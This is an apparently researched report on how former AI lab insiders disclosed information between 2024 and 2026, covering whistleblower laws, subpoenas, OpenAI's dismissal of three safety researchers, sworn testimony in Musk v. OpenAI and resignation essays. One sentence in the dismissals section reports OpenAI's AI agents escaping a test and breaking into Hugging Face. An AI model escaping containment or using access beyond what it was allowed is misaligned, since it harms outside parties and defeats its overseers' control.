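Only the European Union's rules can protect someone who publishes an essay. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers people who learned of a breach through their current or past work. Since 2 August 2026, it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language, but the Commission warned early users that protection against retaliation for AI Act reports would not start until August 2026.

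Under the directive, a whistleblower usually has to go to an authority before the public. She may publish if the authority takes no appropriate action, normally within three months. She may also publish at once if she reasonably believes that the public interest is in imminent danger, or that an official report would lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. If she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, the company can't hold her liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and no contract can waive this protection.

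An American researcher can't count on the protections in the EU whistleblower directive. EU countries apply it through their own employment laws, which probably don't cover a dispute between a San Francisco company and its former employee. London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, is also outside the EU. The EU's AI Office would accept a report from either city but couldn't promise the sender much protection from her employer.

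New York State's whistleblower law is older and broader than California's. Since January 2022, section 740 of the state's Labor Law has protected former employees and many contractors as well as current staff. They may report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nothing illegal has happened. They can report to Congress, state legislatures and elected local bodies such as the New York City Council, among others, but must usually make a good-faith effort to warn the employer first. Courts have generally limited the law to people who worked in New York, which excludes most frontier lab researchers.

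| Protection | In force from | Subject of the report | Former employees | Public essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | 2011 | Possible securities violations | Yes | No |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | January 2022 in its present form | Illegal acts and dangers to public health or safety | Yes | No |
| SB 53 | January 2026 | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Not mentioned | No |
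| Federal AI bill | Not in force by October 2026 | AI dangers, security lapses and breaches of federal law | Yes | No |
| EU directive, for the AI Act | August 2026 | Breaches of the AI Act | Yes | Under conditions |

No former frontier lab researcher seems to have said publicly that one of these laws let them speak. The people who complained to the SEC came closest, since they used a federal rule and stayed anonymous. Others may have reported through the confidential channels, which is how the drafters intended the laws to work, but those reports can't explain why published accounts became more detailed.

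### What a subpoena changes

Unlike most of these laws, a subpoena can let a person disclose confidential information in public. Courts generally won't enforce a private contract that would stop someone from giving evidence the law demands. If a court or legislature orders the Northgate researcher to say how many runs Heron failed, she can answer without breaking her confidentiality agreement. Many agreements explicitly allow this, and some, like OpenAI's exit agreement, require the witness to notify the company.

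Such notice gives the company time to ask a court to narrow the subpoena or keep trade secrets out of the public record. The witness may disclose only what the order requires. If a committee asks about the Heron test, she can't safely disclose Northgate's plans for its next model as well. But once she has answered in open session, anyone can repeat the answer, and the company will find it hard to argue that the information is still secret.

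Someone who testifies voluntarily doesn't get this release. Lawyers therefore sometimes ask a committee for a "friendly" subpoena, so that a willing client can say the law compelled her to testify. Helen Toner's caution at the 2024 Senate hearing suggests she didn't think appearing before Congress had lifted her confidentiality obligations.

In September 2026, the New York City Council used subpoenas to get AI companies to a public hearing. The Speaker, Julie Menin, wrote to five companies in mid-September. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta agreed, Google and Anthropic declined, and Menin then authorised subpoenas for every company except Meta. OpenAI and Google agreed to testify on Sunday 27 September, the day before she was due to serve them, and Anthropic agreed late that night. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had not answered, so Menin subpoenaed it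 on Monday. The Council could have asked the New York State Supreme Court to enforce the subpoena. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that by the morning of the hearing on 5 October, SpaceXAI had responded but would probably not send anyone.

The threat of subpoenas clearly worked on three companies, but it did not help former researchers with confidentiality agreements. The subpoenas went to companies, which chose their own witnesses. Anthropic sent the head of its Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, while the other three sent policy staff. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) says Coxon came at Menin's request. Two other former researchers, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, were also due to testify, and there is no sign that the Council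 subpoenaed any of the three researchers. They could decide what to say, within any confidentiality agreements they had signed.

Menin also invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". One of her bills would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines resulting from their reports. That might offset some of the money a person risks by speaking, but the bill was still only a proposal at the time of the hearing.

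Under the usual American rule, nobody can win a defamation suit over a witness's relevant statements to a legislature, even false ones, although states differ on whether local councils count. This immunity doesn't clearly cover claims for breach of contract. Section 740 would protect a former employee who told the Council about a substantial danger, if she had worked in New York. A witness who had worked in California would have to rely on that state's general law, which would protect her only if she described something illegal.

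A frontier lab would look terrible if it sued someone for answering lawmakers' questions about safety. Fear of bad publicity probably protects prominent witnesses better than any of these rules, but it protects unknown employees much less.

### OpenAI's three dismissals

Four days before the hearing, news broke that OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident that July, in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

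Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered a week later, on 8 October, with posts on X and a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that OpenAI had fired them abruptly and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Together, the letter and posts give these accounts of what OpenAI told each of them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
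|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, the outside group investigating the incident | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, so talking to it was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and removed sensitive details from what he sent |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked |

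Korbak said that OpenAI put nothing in writing and never told him which messages were at fault. Wang acknowledged opening a sensitive email by accident, but said she told the executive within minutes. The three also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model might be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own work on keeping models monitorable. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but OpenAI had never raised it with them.

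OpenAI rejected their explanation, saying in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said that each researcher had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also showed NPR an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, such as giving outside auditors continued access. But the company didn't disclose the specific reasons for the firings (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

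Both sides may be partly right. The researchers wrote that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", so Korbak could have believed he was following the rules while a manager believed he was breaking them. OpenAI may also have evidence that it can't publish without exposing confidential information or an employee's private affairs. Still, the researchers gave outsiders much more to check than OpenAI did. A request to the IT department and emails to METR leave records, though OpenAI holds most of them and METR declined to comment.

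This looks much like Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 dismissal, which also involved a document shared with outside researchers. He and the three needed no new whistleblower law to give many details in their first public accounts of being fired. They probably gave so many because they were answering specific accusations.

The dismissals may discourage people who still work at OpenAI from talking to outsiders. Balesni wrote that the company had fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Employees who believe him will be more careful about what they say, and those who believe OpenAI may be just as careful because they can't tell which conversations broke the rules.

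Existing law would probably not have protected the researchers' contacts with METR. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't list those third parties among the recipients of protected disclosures, and neither does the federal bill. The three researchers' letter mentions no whistleblower law, but SB 53 could protect warnings they gave their managers if those warnings concerned catastrophic risks. If one of them sued and showed that such a warning had contributed to the firing, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired that person anyway.

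## Sworn evidence in Musk v. OpenAI, 2025 and 2026

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI drew detailed accounts from former insiders who had said very little when they left. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business with Microsoft's help. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he wanted the court to undo the restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025 and to remove both men from their posts.

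The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had missed the deadline for suing, which was three years according to Fortune (2026). Musk had argued that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI answered that he had stopped donating in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. The court decided the case on timing, so it did not rule on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission or whether the witnesses were right about Altman.

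### Sutskever's memo

Before a trial, each side can demand documents and take depositions. The documents matter as much as the oath because a witness can hardly deny that his old memo exists, even if he planned never to mention it. A lawyer can read out a sentence from the memo and ask the witness whether he wrote it, who gave him the information and what he wanted done about it.

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 with a message that praised the company and didn't mention his role in firing Altman. On 1 October 2025, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned him about that role. LessWrong's *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces excerpts in which Molo goes through a 52-page memo with him, labelled Exhibit 19.

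Sutskever said he wrote the memo in 2023 because the board's independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had asked him to. The request most likely came from D'Angelo, who wanted screenshots. On the first page, Sutskever wrote that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying". When Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination." He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

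Ilya Sutskever told Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said he had been waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

His farewell mentioned none of this. He testified about who received the memo, how it was delivered and what it was for, and his answers can be checked against a document.

Being questioned under legal compulsion explains the change much better than OpenAI's release letters do, since according to Kelsey Piper the letters didn't cover Sutskever. He also doesn't seem to have been trying to tell his story publicly. The Wall Street Journal had published a long account of the firing in March 2025, and he testified that he hadn't spoken to its reporter.

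His stated reason for leaving did not change. He told Molo that he "had a big new vision, and it felt more suitable for a new company", which matches the personal project he mentioned in his farewell. The farewell left out a great deal, but the deposition doesn't prove it false. By October 2025 he sounded less warm. He expected that whoever ended up in charge of AGI would most likely be good at wielding power, and he compared choosing that person to choosing between politicians.

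Eddy then asked where the claims in the memo had come from. Many came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time.

| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | Person he didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman once ran, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, repeating what the OpenAI executive Brad Lightcap had told her | Lightcap |
| Altman lied to Murati about the view of Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, on a safety review | Murati, with screenshots | Kwon |
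| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him critical feedback | Partly documents from Murati | Diane Yoon, who attended some of their meetings |
| Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own experience | |

Sutskever said "It didn't occur to me" when asked why he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo. The Y Combinator claim had passed through two people before he wrote it down, and Paul Graham, a co-founder of the firm, has publicly denied that it fired Altman. But Sutskever himself had heard the conflicting promises about how the company would be run, although Eddy questioned whether they amounted to lying.

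The memo is specific but not first-hand. It contains names, screenshots and many pages of incidents, few of which its author had checked. He conceded this about the safety review, saying "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He said he had learned no facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called the process that led to the firing "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". Musk's lawyer would have had little reason to seek these admissions.

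Even under compulsion, Sutskever left some questions unanswered. He couldn't remember when D'Angelo had asked for the memo, and he wasn't sure which month he had resigned. His lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, told him not to say how much his stake in OpenAI was worth, though he said its value had risen since he left. He thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, but he had seen no bills and wasn't certain. Such a financial interest would normally make a witness gentler on the company, so it might be a reason to examine his regrets about the memo more closely, but not to discount his criticism of Altman.

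At the end of Sutskever's deposition, Musk's lawyer Molo complained that nobody had given his side the memo about Brockman. Agnolucci replied that Musk's lawyers had known about the memo and never asked for it. Lawyers can get only the documents they think to request, and a witness has no duty to mention the others. The public may have to wait longer than the lawyers do, because the lawyers had marked the deposition highly confidential and people outside the case could read excerpts only later.

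Sutskever also testified at the trial, on 11 May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he confirmed writing the memo and said he had later backtracked and signed a letter supporting Altman's return.

### Murati's recorded evidence

When Murati resigned in September 2024, she was even less forthcoming than Sutskever, saying she wanted time and space for her own exploration. On 6 May 2026 the jury watched a recording of her sworn testimony. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he had undermined her in her job and had at times deceived her.

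Murati's most specific example was about the Deployment Safety Board. In October 2023, Microsoft described it as a joint panel with OpenAI that reviews powerful models before their first release, under processes that date from 2021. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board. As she understood it, they had not. Asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said "no".

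This appears to be the incident in Sutskever's memo, and the model appears to be GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of GPT-4 from late 2023. Murati's evidence is better than the memo because Altman spoke to her directly. A fact-checker would also want evidence from Kwon, who would know best what the legal team had decided. Sutskever didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board.

In her recorded deposition, McCauley also accused Altman of misleading people about that review. Sutskever got the story from Murati, and McCauley received Sutskever's memo. Unless McCauley had another source, all three accounts rest on Murati's word and her screenshots.

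Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to explain his firing more fully, because she feared the company was "completely blowing up". This makes her harder to dismiss as his enemy, although she now runs an AI company that competes with OpenAI.

Reporters in the courtroom disagreed about whom Murati had described as "creating chaos" among the executives. Bloomberg wrote that she meant Musk, while Khaleej Times wrote that she meant Altman. Bloomberg's version is probably a mistake, since the other fits the rest of her evidence.

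### Campbell's farewell and her testimony

Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on safety policies for customers' use of its models, then moved to policy research under Miles Brundage. She left at the end of November 2024, six months after OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, and posted online the message she had written to her colleagues.

Her message was mild. She wrote that she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts" of the past year and by the loss of many people who had shaped the company's culture. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* called the message "much vaguer" than Brundage's announcement of the month before. The message contains about six checkable details, including her length of service and the subjects she had worked on. Only one of them, the end of the AGI Readiness team, is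 about OpenAI's conduct, and Brundage had already made that public.

Campbell signed the former employees' amicus brief in April 2025. The judge did not accept the brief, but Campbell testified for Musk before the same judge on 7 May 2026. According to the Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, she said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products. She said it had dissolved both teams that worked on the long-term risks of AI. Their members could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, and she thought it would be "difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work".

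The Piedmont Exedra reports that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that both teams were being disbanded. That date can't be right for the superalignment team, which OpenAI had dissolved in May 2024. Either the reporter or Campbell conflated two events.

Campbell also testified about the board crisis of November 2023, which her farewell had left out. After Altman's return, she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. She had nevertheless supported his return because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and end up inside Microsoft, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which quotes Business Insider's report. Hundreds of employees had called for Altman's reinstatement, which outsiders often took as a sign of trust in him. Campbell's answer shows that at least one employee had a different motive, which she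 had little occasion to explain before a lawyer asked her about it.

Some of what she said in court was already in her farewell, put more politely. In it, she reminded colleagues that what they were building was "not just another tech product" and that their approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems. Her opinion may have changed very little between 2024, when she was giving advice to people she liked, and 2026, when she was answering questions about what the company had done.

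On cross-examination by OpenAI's side, she conceded three points. The first was that the company had probably needed large amounts of funding. She accepted that commercial AI products required computing power such as Microsoft supplied, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". These answers are compatible if the mission is something other than building AGI, which is what she had told colleagues in her farewell. OpenAI could reply that a laboratory without the money to build AGI would have no say in how others build it.

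Her second concession was that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own AI company. She had never worked at xAI, so this is weak evidence about xAI, but it shows that her criticism of OpenAI was not a claim that it was worse than its rivals. Her third concession was about her main example of a failed safety process.

### Microsoft's test in India

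In that example, Microsoft released GPT-4 to users in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. People had been telling parts of this story for more than three years.

In the earliest known account, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 that a chatbot named Sydney had said "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) found the post the following February, after the new Bing chatbot had begun to unsettle users elsewhere. *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It* (Al-Sibai) reported that Microsoft then confirmed it had tested the chatbot in India. Microsoft said that Sydney was based on "earlier models". The test was therefore public knowledge 16 months before any former OpenAI employee spoke of it, but the public didn't know that GPT-4 was involved or that anyone had skipped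 a review.

In its October 2023 description of the safety board, Microsoft wrote that it had used the review process for several models, "including GPT-4". That could be accurate about the worldwide launch of GPT-4 in March 2023, but a reader would not have guessed that some people in India had received the model months earlier.

Daniel Kokotajlo gave the New York Times both missing parts in June 2024, in the second-hand complaint that Platformer singled out. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4. OpenAI's general statement to the paper didn't address the claim.

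Microsoft then withdrew its denial, and had done so by August 2024, when lawmakers mentioned the reversal in a letter to Altman. It therefore conceded the central point within about two months of Kokotajlo's interview, without an oath or subpoena. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* places the reversal after a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, so either that date is wrong or Microsoft confirmed the test twice.

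Helen Toner told the story next. She had been a director, not an employee, at the time of the test, and like Kokotajlo she must have learned of it from others. Kokotajlo saw the incident as an example of haste, but it mattered to a director because it suggested the board might not find out when the company's safety processes had failed. In an interview in May 2024 she had already complained that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. When she testified to the Senate that September, she discussed only incidents the press had covered, which by then included this one.

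Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker added the most new detail. According to Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, but Microsoft went ahead anyway. McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the breach was "kind of completely ignored". According to the same summary, Microsoft didn't tell OpenAI's leaders at the time. If Altman didn't know by the time of the board meeting, he wasn't hiding anything from the board, but the summary doesn't make clear when he found out.

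Campbell's account, a month later, was the first of these to be tested in cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers. She said the model was released before the safety board reviewed it. She then made her third concession, that the model itself posed no great risk. Her testimony made the incident seem less serious than earlier readers might have imagined, because it left a complaint about procedure rather than a dangerous release. The complaint still has some force, because a review is meant to find out whether a model is dangerous, and Microsoft couldn't have relied on the result of a review that hadn't happened.

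The incident also reflects more on Microsoft than on OpenAI, which had reportedly objected. OpenAI should be judged by how it responded once it knew, and the best evidence of that is still Hilton's remark to two journalists.

### Toner's four accounts

Unlike the researchers, Toner was never an OpenAI employee. The letters releasing former staff from non-disparagement clauses were not meant for people like her, and there is no evidence that she had signed such a clause.

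Her first public account was the board's joint statement of 17 November 2023, which said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. The directors may have had a good reason, since much of their evidence came from Sutskever and Murati, who both still worked under Altman. The directors could hardly have published the screenshots without exposing them as the source.

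Six months later she was far more specific. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported her podcast interview on 29 May. Its most repeated detail was that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. The release letters OpenAI had sent less than a week earlier can't have freed her to speak, which is a reason not to read too much into the timing of other people's accounts. Her decision to speak may have had more to do with the end of the law firm WilmerHale's investigation into the firing, two months before.

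She was more guarded at the Senate hearing that September. In her recorded deposition, which the jury saw in the same week as Murati's, she returned to the subject of ChatGPT. According to the Daily Journal, she said she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things". She said that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" and that there was no single cause. By her account, it started when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. Business Insider reports that she said the board feared Altman was "inserting words into other people's mouths" to get what he wanted.

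The board's central accusation, about candour, was the same in 2026 as in 2023. Toner added most of the new material to her account in her voluntary interview of May 2024, and comparatively little in her sworn evidence. Sutskever added most of his under oath, probably because he had told almost none of his story before the lawyers reached him, while Toner had already told hers.

Shivon Zilis, another former director, gave her some support, testifying that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling it. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but board records should show whether anyone had told the directors.

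Sutskever's answers to OpenAI's lawyer included details that were awkward for Toner. He had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a sitting director to publish an article that criticized OpenAI and, as he recalled, praised Anthropic. At one point he had supported removing her. He remembered executives warning the board, after the firing, that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and Toner replying, in substance, that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever also described a proposal, that same weekend, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He opposed the idea and recalled Toner as its strongest supporter on the board, though he didn't know which side had made the first approach. The proposal fell through within days.

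### The defence's case

Musk's lawyers called Campbell and used the testimony of Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever to attack Altman's honesty. They put that testimony to Altman when he took the stand on 12 May, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He answered, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Tech Brew reported that OpenAI's side, in a later filing, called the cross-examination "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". That is unfair to Murati, who testified to what Altman had told her, but it reasonably describes parts of Sutskever's memo.

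OpenAI's main argument, which had little to do with Altman's character, was that Musk had no objection to a commercial OpenAI as long as he ran it, and that he sued to hurt a competitor of xAI. Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise the money needed to develop safe and powerful AI. He also said that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI for himself, had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted his children to inherit that control. Brockman supported this account of Musk, recalling a meeting at which Musk said that "people needed to know he was in charge".

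Musk's own testimony gave the argument some support. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked him whether running an AI company for profit created a safety risk, and Musk said it created some. When Savitt asked whether xAI had the same risk, Musk answered "Yes," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

A lawyer for Microsoft pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, whether there was any part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer, who charged $1,500 an hour for his opinion, said that the nonprofit could have had more. His criticisms of OpenAI also depended on facts that Molo asked him to assume, including that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review.

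This evidence is a biased sample of what former insiders know, because Musk's side chose witnesses who would help it and asked about the episodes that made Altman look worst. Cross-examination corrected some of this. Without it, the court would not have heard Campbell's concessions, and Sutskever might never have been asked how many of his claims he had checked. But it could not supply testimony from people neither side called, or on subjects neither side wanted to raise.

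The judge narrowed the subjects further, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). So the witnesses gave far more detail about who had said what in November 2023 than about whether OpenAI's models were safe. Saunders's claim that hundreds of staff could have stolen GPT-4 and Leike's complaint about compute would have been worth testing under oath, but they had little bearing on whether OpenAI had broken a promise to a donor.

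The jury never had to weigh the testimony, but Tech Brew reported before the verdict that allegations discussed at the trial had prompted a House Oversight Committee inquiry. It also reported that Republican attorneys general wanted the SEC to review Altman's investments.

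## First statements by Sharma, Hitzig, Turner and Robinson in 2026

In February 2026, before Musk's lawsuit went to trial, two researchers left frontier labs in the same week. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted his resignation letter on X. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, explained her departure in the New York Times. News reports such as *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) treated the departures as one story, but an outsider could check far more of Hitzig's account than of Sharma's.

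### Sharma's letter and Hitzig's essay

Sharma wrote in his letter that "the world is in peril", as quoted in Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026). He blamed AI, biological weapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises". He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at Anthropic, how hard it is to let values govern actions. He didn't say which value Anthropic had set aside, when, or who had decided to. The parts that can be checked describe his own work, such as defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism.

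The blog Intelligibberish called Sharma's letter "deliberately ambiguous about specifics", though someone with no single incident in mind might write the same way. Another blog, Future Humanism, took Sharma to mean that institutional pressure routinely overrides safety values, and said the week's other events made this more likely. But the other researchers who left that week came from OpenAI and xAI, so their departures are weak evidence about Anthropic.

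Sharma said he would move back to Britain and become invisible for a while. He seems to have added nothing specific about Anthropic since.

Hitzig objected to OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. She pointed out that people tell the chatbot about their medical fears, their relationships and their beliefs about God, often assuming that it has no ulterior motive. She wrote that advertising built on these disclosures creates a "potential for manipulating users in ways we don't have the tools to understand" (quoted in Intelligibberish, *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing*, 2026). She accepted that OpenAI's first advertisements would probably follow its announced rules, which were to label them and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers, but she expected commercial pressure to weaken those rules later.

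Hitzig's main fact, that OpenAI was testing advertisements, was checkable but not new, because the company had announced it. She relied mostly on public facts and her own reasoning, though an insider might have said who had argued against the plan, or what OpenAI's own research showed about users who confide in ChatGPT. She too seems to have disclosed nothing further about the company since.

### Turner's essay

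Alex Turner, a research scientist who works on AI alignment, left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026 and published a long essay about his departure in July. It is the most detailed first statement by any of the researchers who resigned.

Turner began his campaign after officers of the US Department of Homeland Security shot two people dead in January and he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in that department. He wanted Google to stop selling them. By late February he was mainly trying to prevent a deal with the Pentagon, which was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. A company that agreed could no longer forbid autonomous weapons or mass surveillance where the law permitted them. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk.

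| Date (2026) | What Turner reports | Who or what could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | He asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, how to help end the cloud sales. Dean suggested emailing three chief executives, who never replied. | Dean, the messages |
| 26 February | He urged DeepMind colleagues in an internal channel to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 reacted with a heart. | DeepMind staff |
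| Soon after | About 250 colleagues signed his petition to Dean. | The New York Times, which reported on it |
| 9 March | Dean signed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic. | The court file |
| 17 March | He had lunch with Dean in Mountain View and proposed a review body for contracts. | Dean |
| 1 April | He wrote to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. | Hassabis, the messages |
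| 27 April | He learned from a Signal group at 11.45 pm that Google had signed. | Members of the group, that day's press |

Turner knew most of this first-hand, and almost all of it was new to the public, except for the petition and the brief. He also described the proposal, which consisted of 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules. The chief scientist would appoint a review body to advise on contracts. Google's cloud division, which sells the services, would hold two of its seven seats. The body could delay a deal by at most ten days. Managers could overrule it, but a yearly report to all AI staff would record that they had. Turner expected to give up some provisions in negotiation, such as a right to appeal to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and included them for that purpose.

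By Turner's account, the two policy staff didn't answer at first. After a reminder, one of them referred him to their subordinates, who seemed excited by the proposal but told him he wouldn't hear back for months. He replied to the two senior staff that the Pentagon had given its AI contractors a deadline of 8 July, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. He heard nothing more. Throughout March, other senior managers had assured him that Google would never sign such a deal, but he had circulated a memo predicting that it would.

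### How he handled private material

Turner disclosed some of what he had seen or heard at work and withheld the rest. He reproduced his own post from the internal channel. He quoted only the parts of the petition that the New York Times had already printed, because he had told colleagues that the petition was not public. He reported that Dean didn't take up his suggestion that Dean head the review body, but refused to describe the rest of their lunch. He did not name the two policy staff, the senior colleagues who had promised to back Dean, or one senior person who he said was working hard to stop the deal.

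He had written the proposal on vacation days and published it in a generic form that any seller of cloud services and AI could use. During the campaign he had avoided talking to journalists, even off the record.

Turner was less reserved about people outside Google. In February he had attended a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose leaders promised on stage to poll members about a statement supporting Anthropic. The poll never took place. He named the interim director, Mark Nitzberg, and paraphrased the reasons Nitzberg had given him privately, one of which was that Anthropic had by then made its own statement.

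Confidentiality terms as broad as OpenAI's would cover much of what Turner published about Google. But he disclosed nothing about how DeepMind's models work. Most of the inside information he gave was about what he wrote, whom he sent it to and whether they answered. A researcher describing a failed safety test could not avoid revealing company secrets as easily.

His discretion also makes his argument harder to judge, because the lunch with Dean is central to it. Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign, but never made the threat. He infers this because he thinks a threat would have led to some binding limits in the deal. The inference is weak, since Dean may have threatened to leave without changing anyone's mind. Dean did leave Google that summer, and on 5 August Turner added a note to the essay praising him for it, but acknowledged that no public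 information connected the departure with the Pentagon.

Turner also claims that his campaign made the Pentagon more hesitant about Google, and he has better evidence for this. He says he recruited eight of the 18 DeepMind employees who signed the brief for Anthropic, and introduced Dean to it. The New York Times reported on 18 March that the Google signatures had added to some officials' doubts about the company. It also traced those doubts to Google's withdrawal from a military project in 2018 after staff protests.

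The shorter versions of Turner's story are harsher than his essay. In a thread that he reposted on Substack as turntrout, he wrote that the policy staff let the proposal "wilt unattended until Google signed the deal". The essay's introduction uses the same phrase, but the essay later describes a meeting with the policy staff's subordinates. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, his condensed account for the newsletter Transformer, includes the "initial review by relatively junior staff" that the thread left out.

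His description of the contract changed in a similar way. In the thread he wrote that Google had sold its AI "without restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". In the essay he explained that the contract does contain language about what the AI should not do, but he considers it worthless because it isn't binding. He seems to have known the terms only from press reports, and in the Transformer version he wrote that the deal "reportedly" has fewer restrictions than OpenAI's.

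### What he added under subpoena

Turner testified to the New York City Council by video link on 5 October 2026. The Council had subpoenaed him and Daniel Kokotajlo, according to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026). Turner could therefore answer the Council's questions without breaching a confidentiality agreement.

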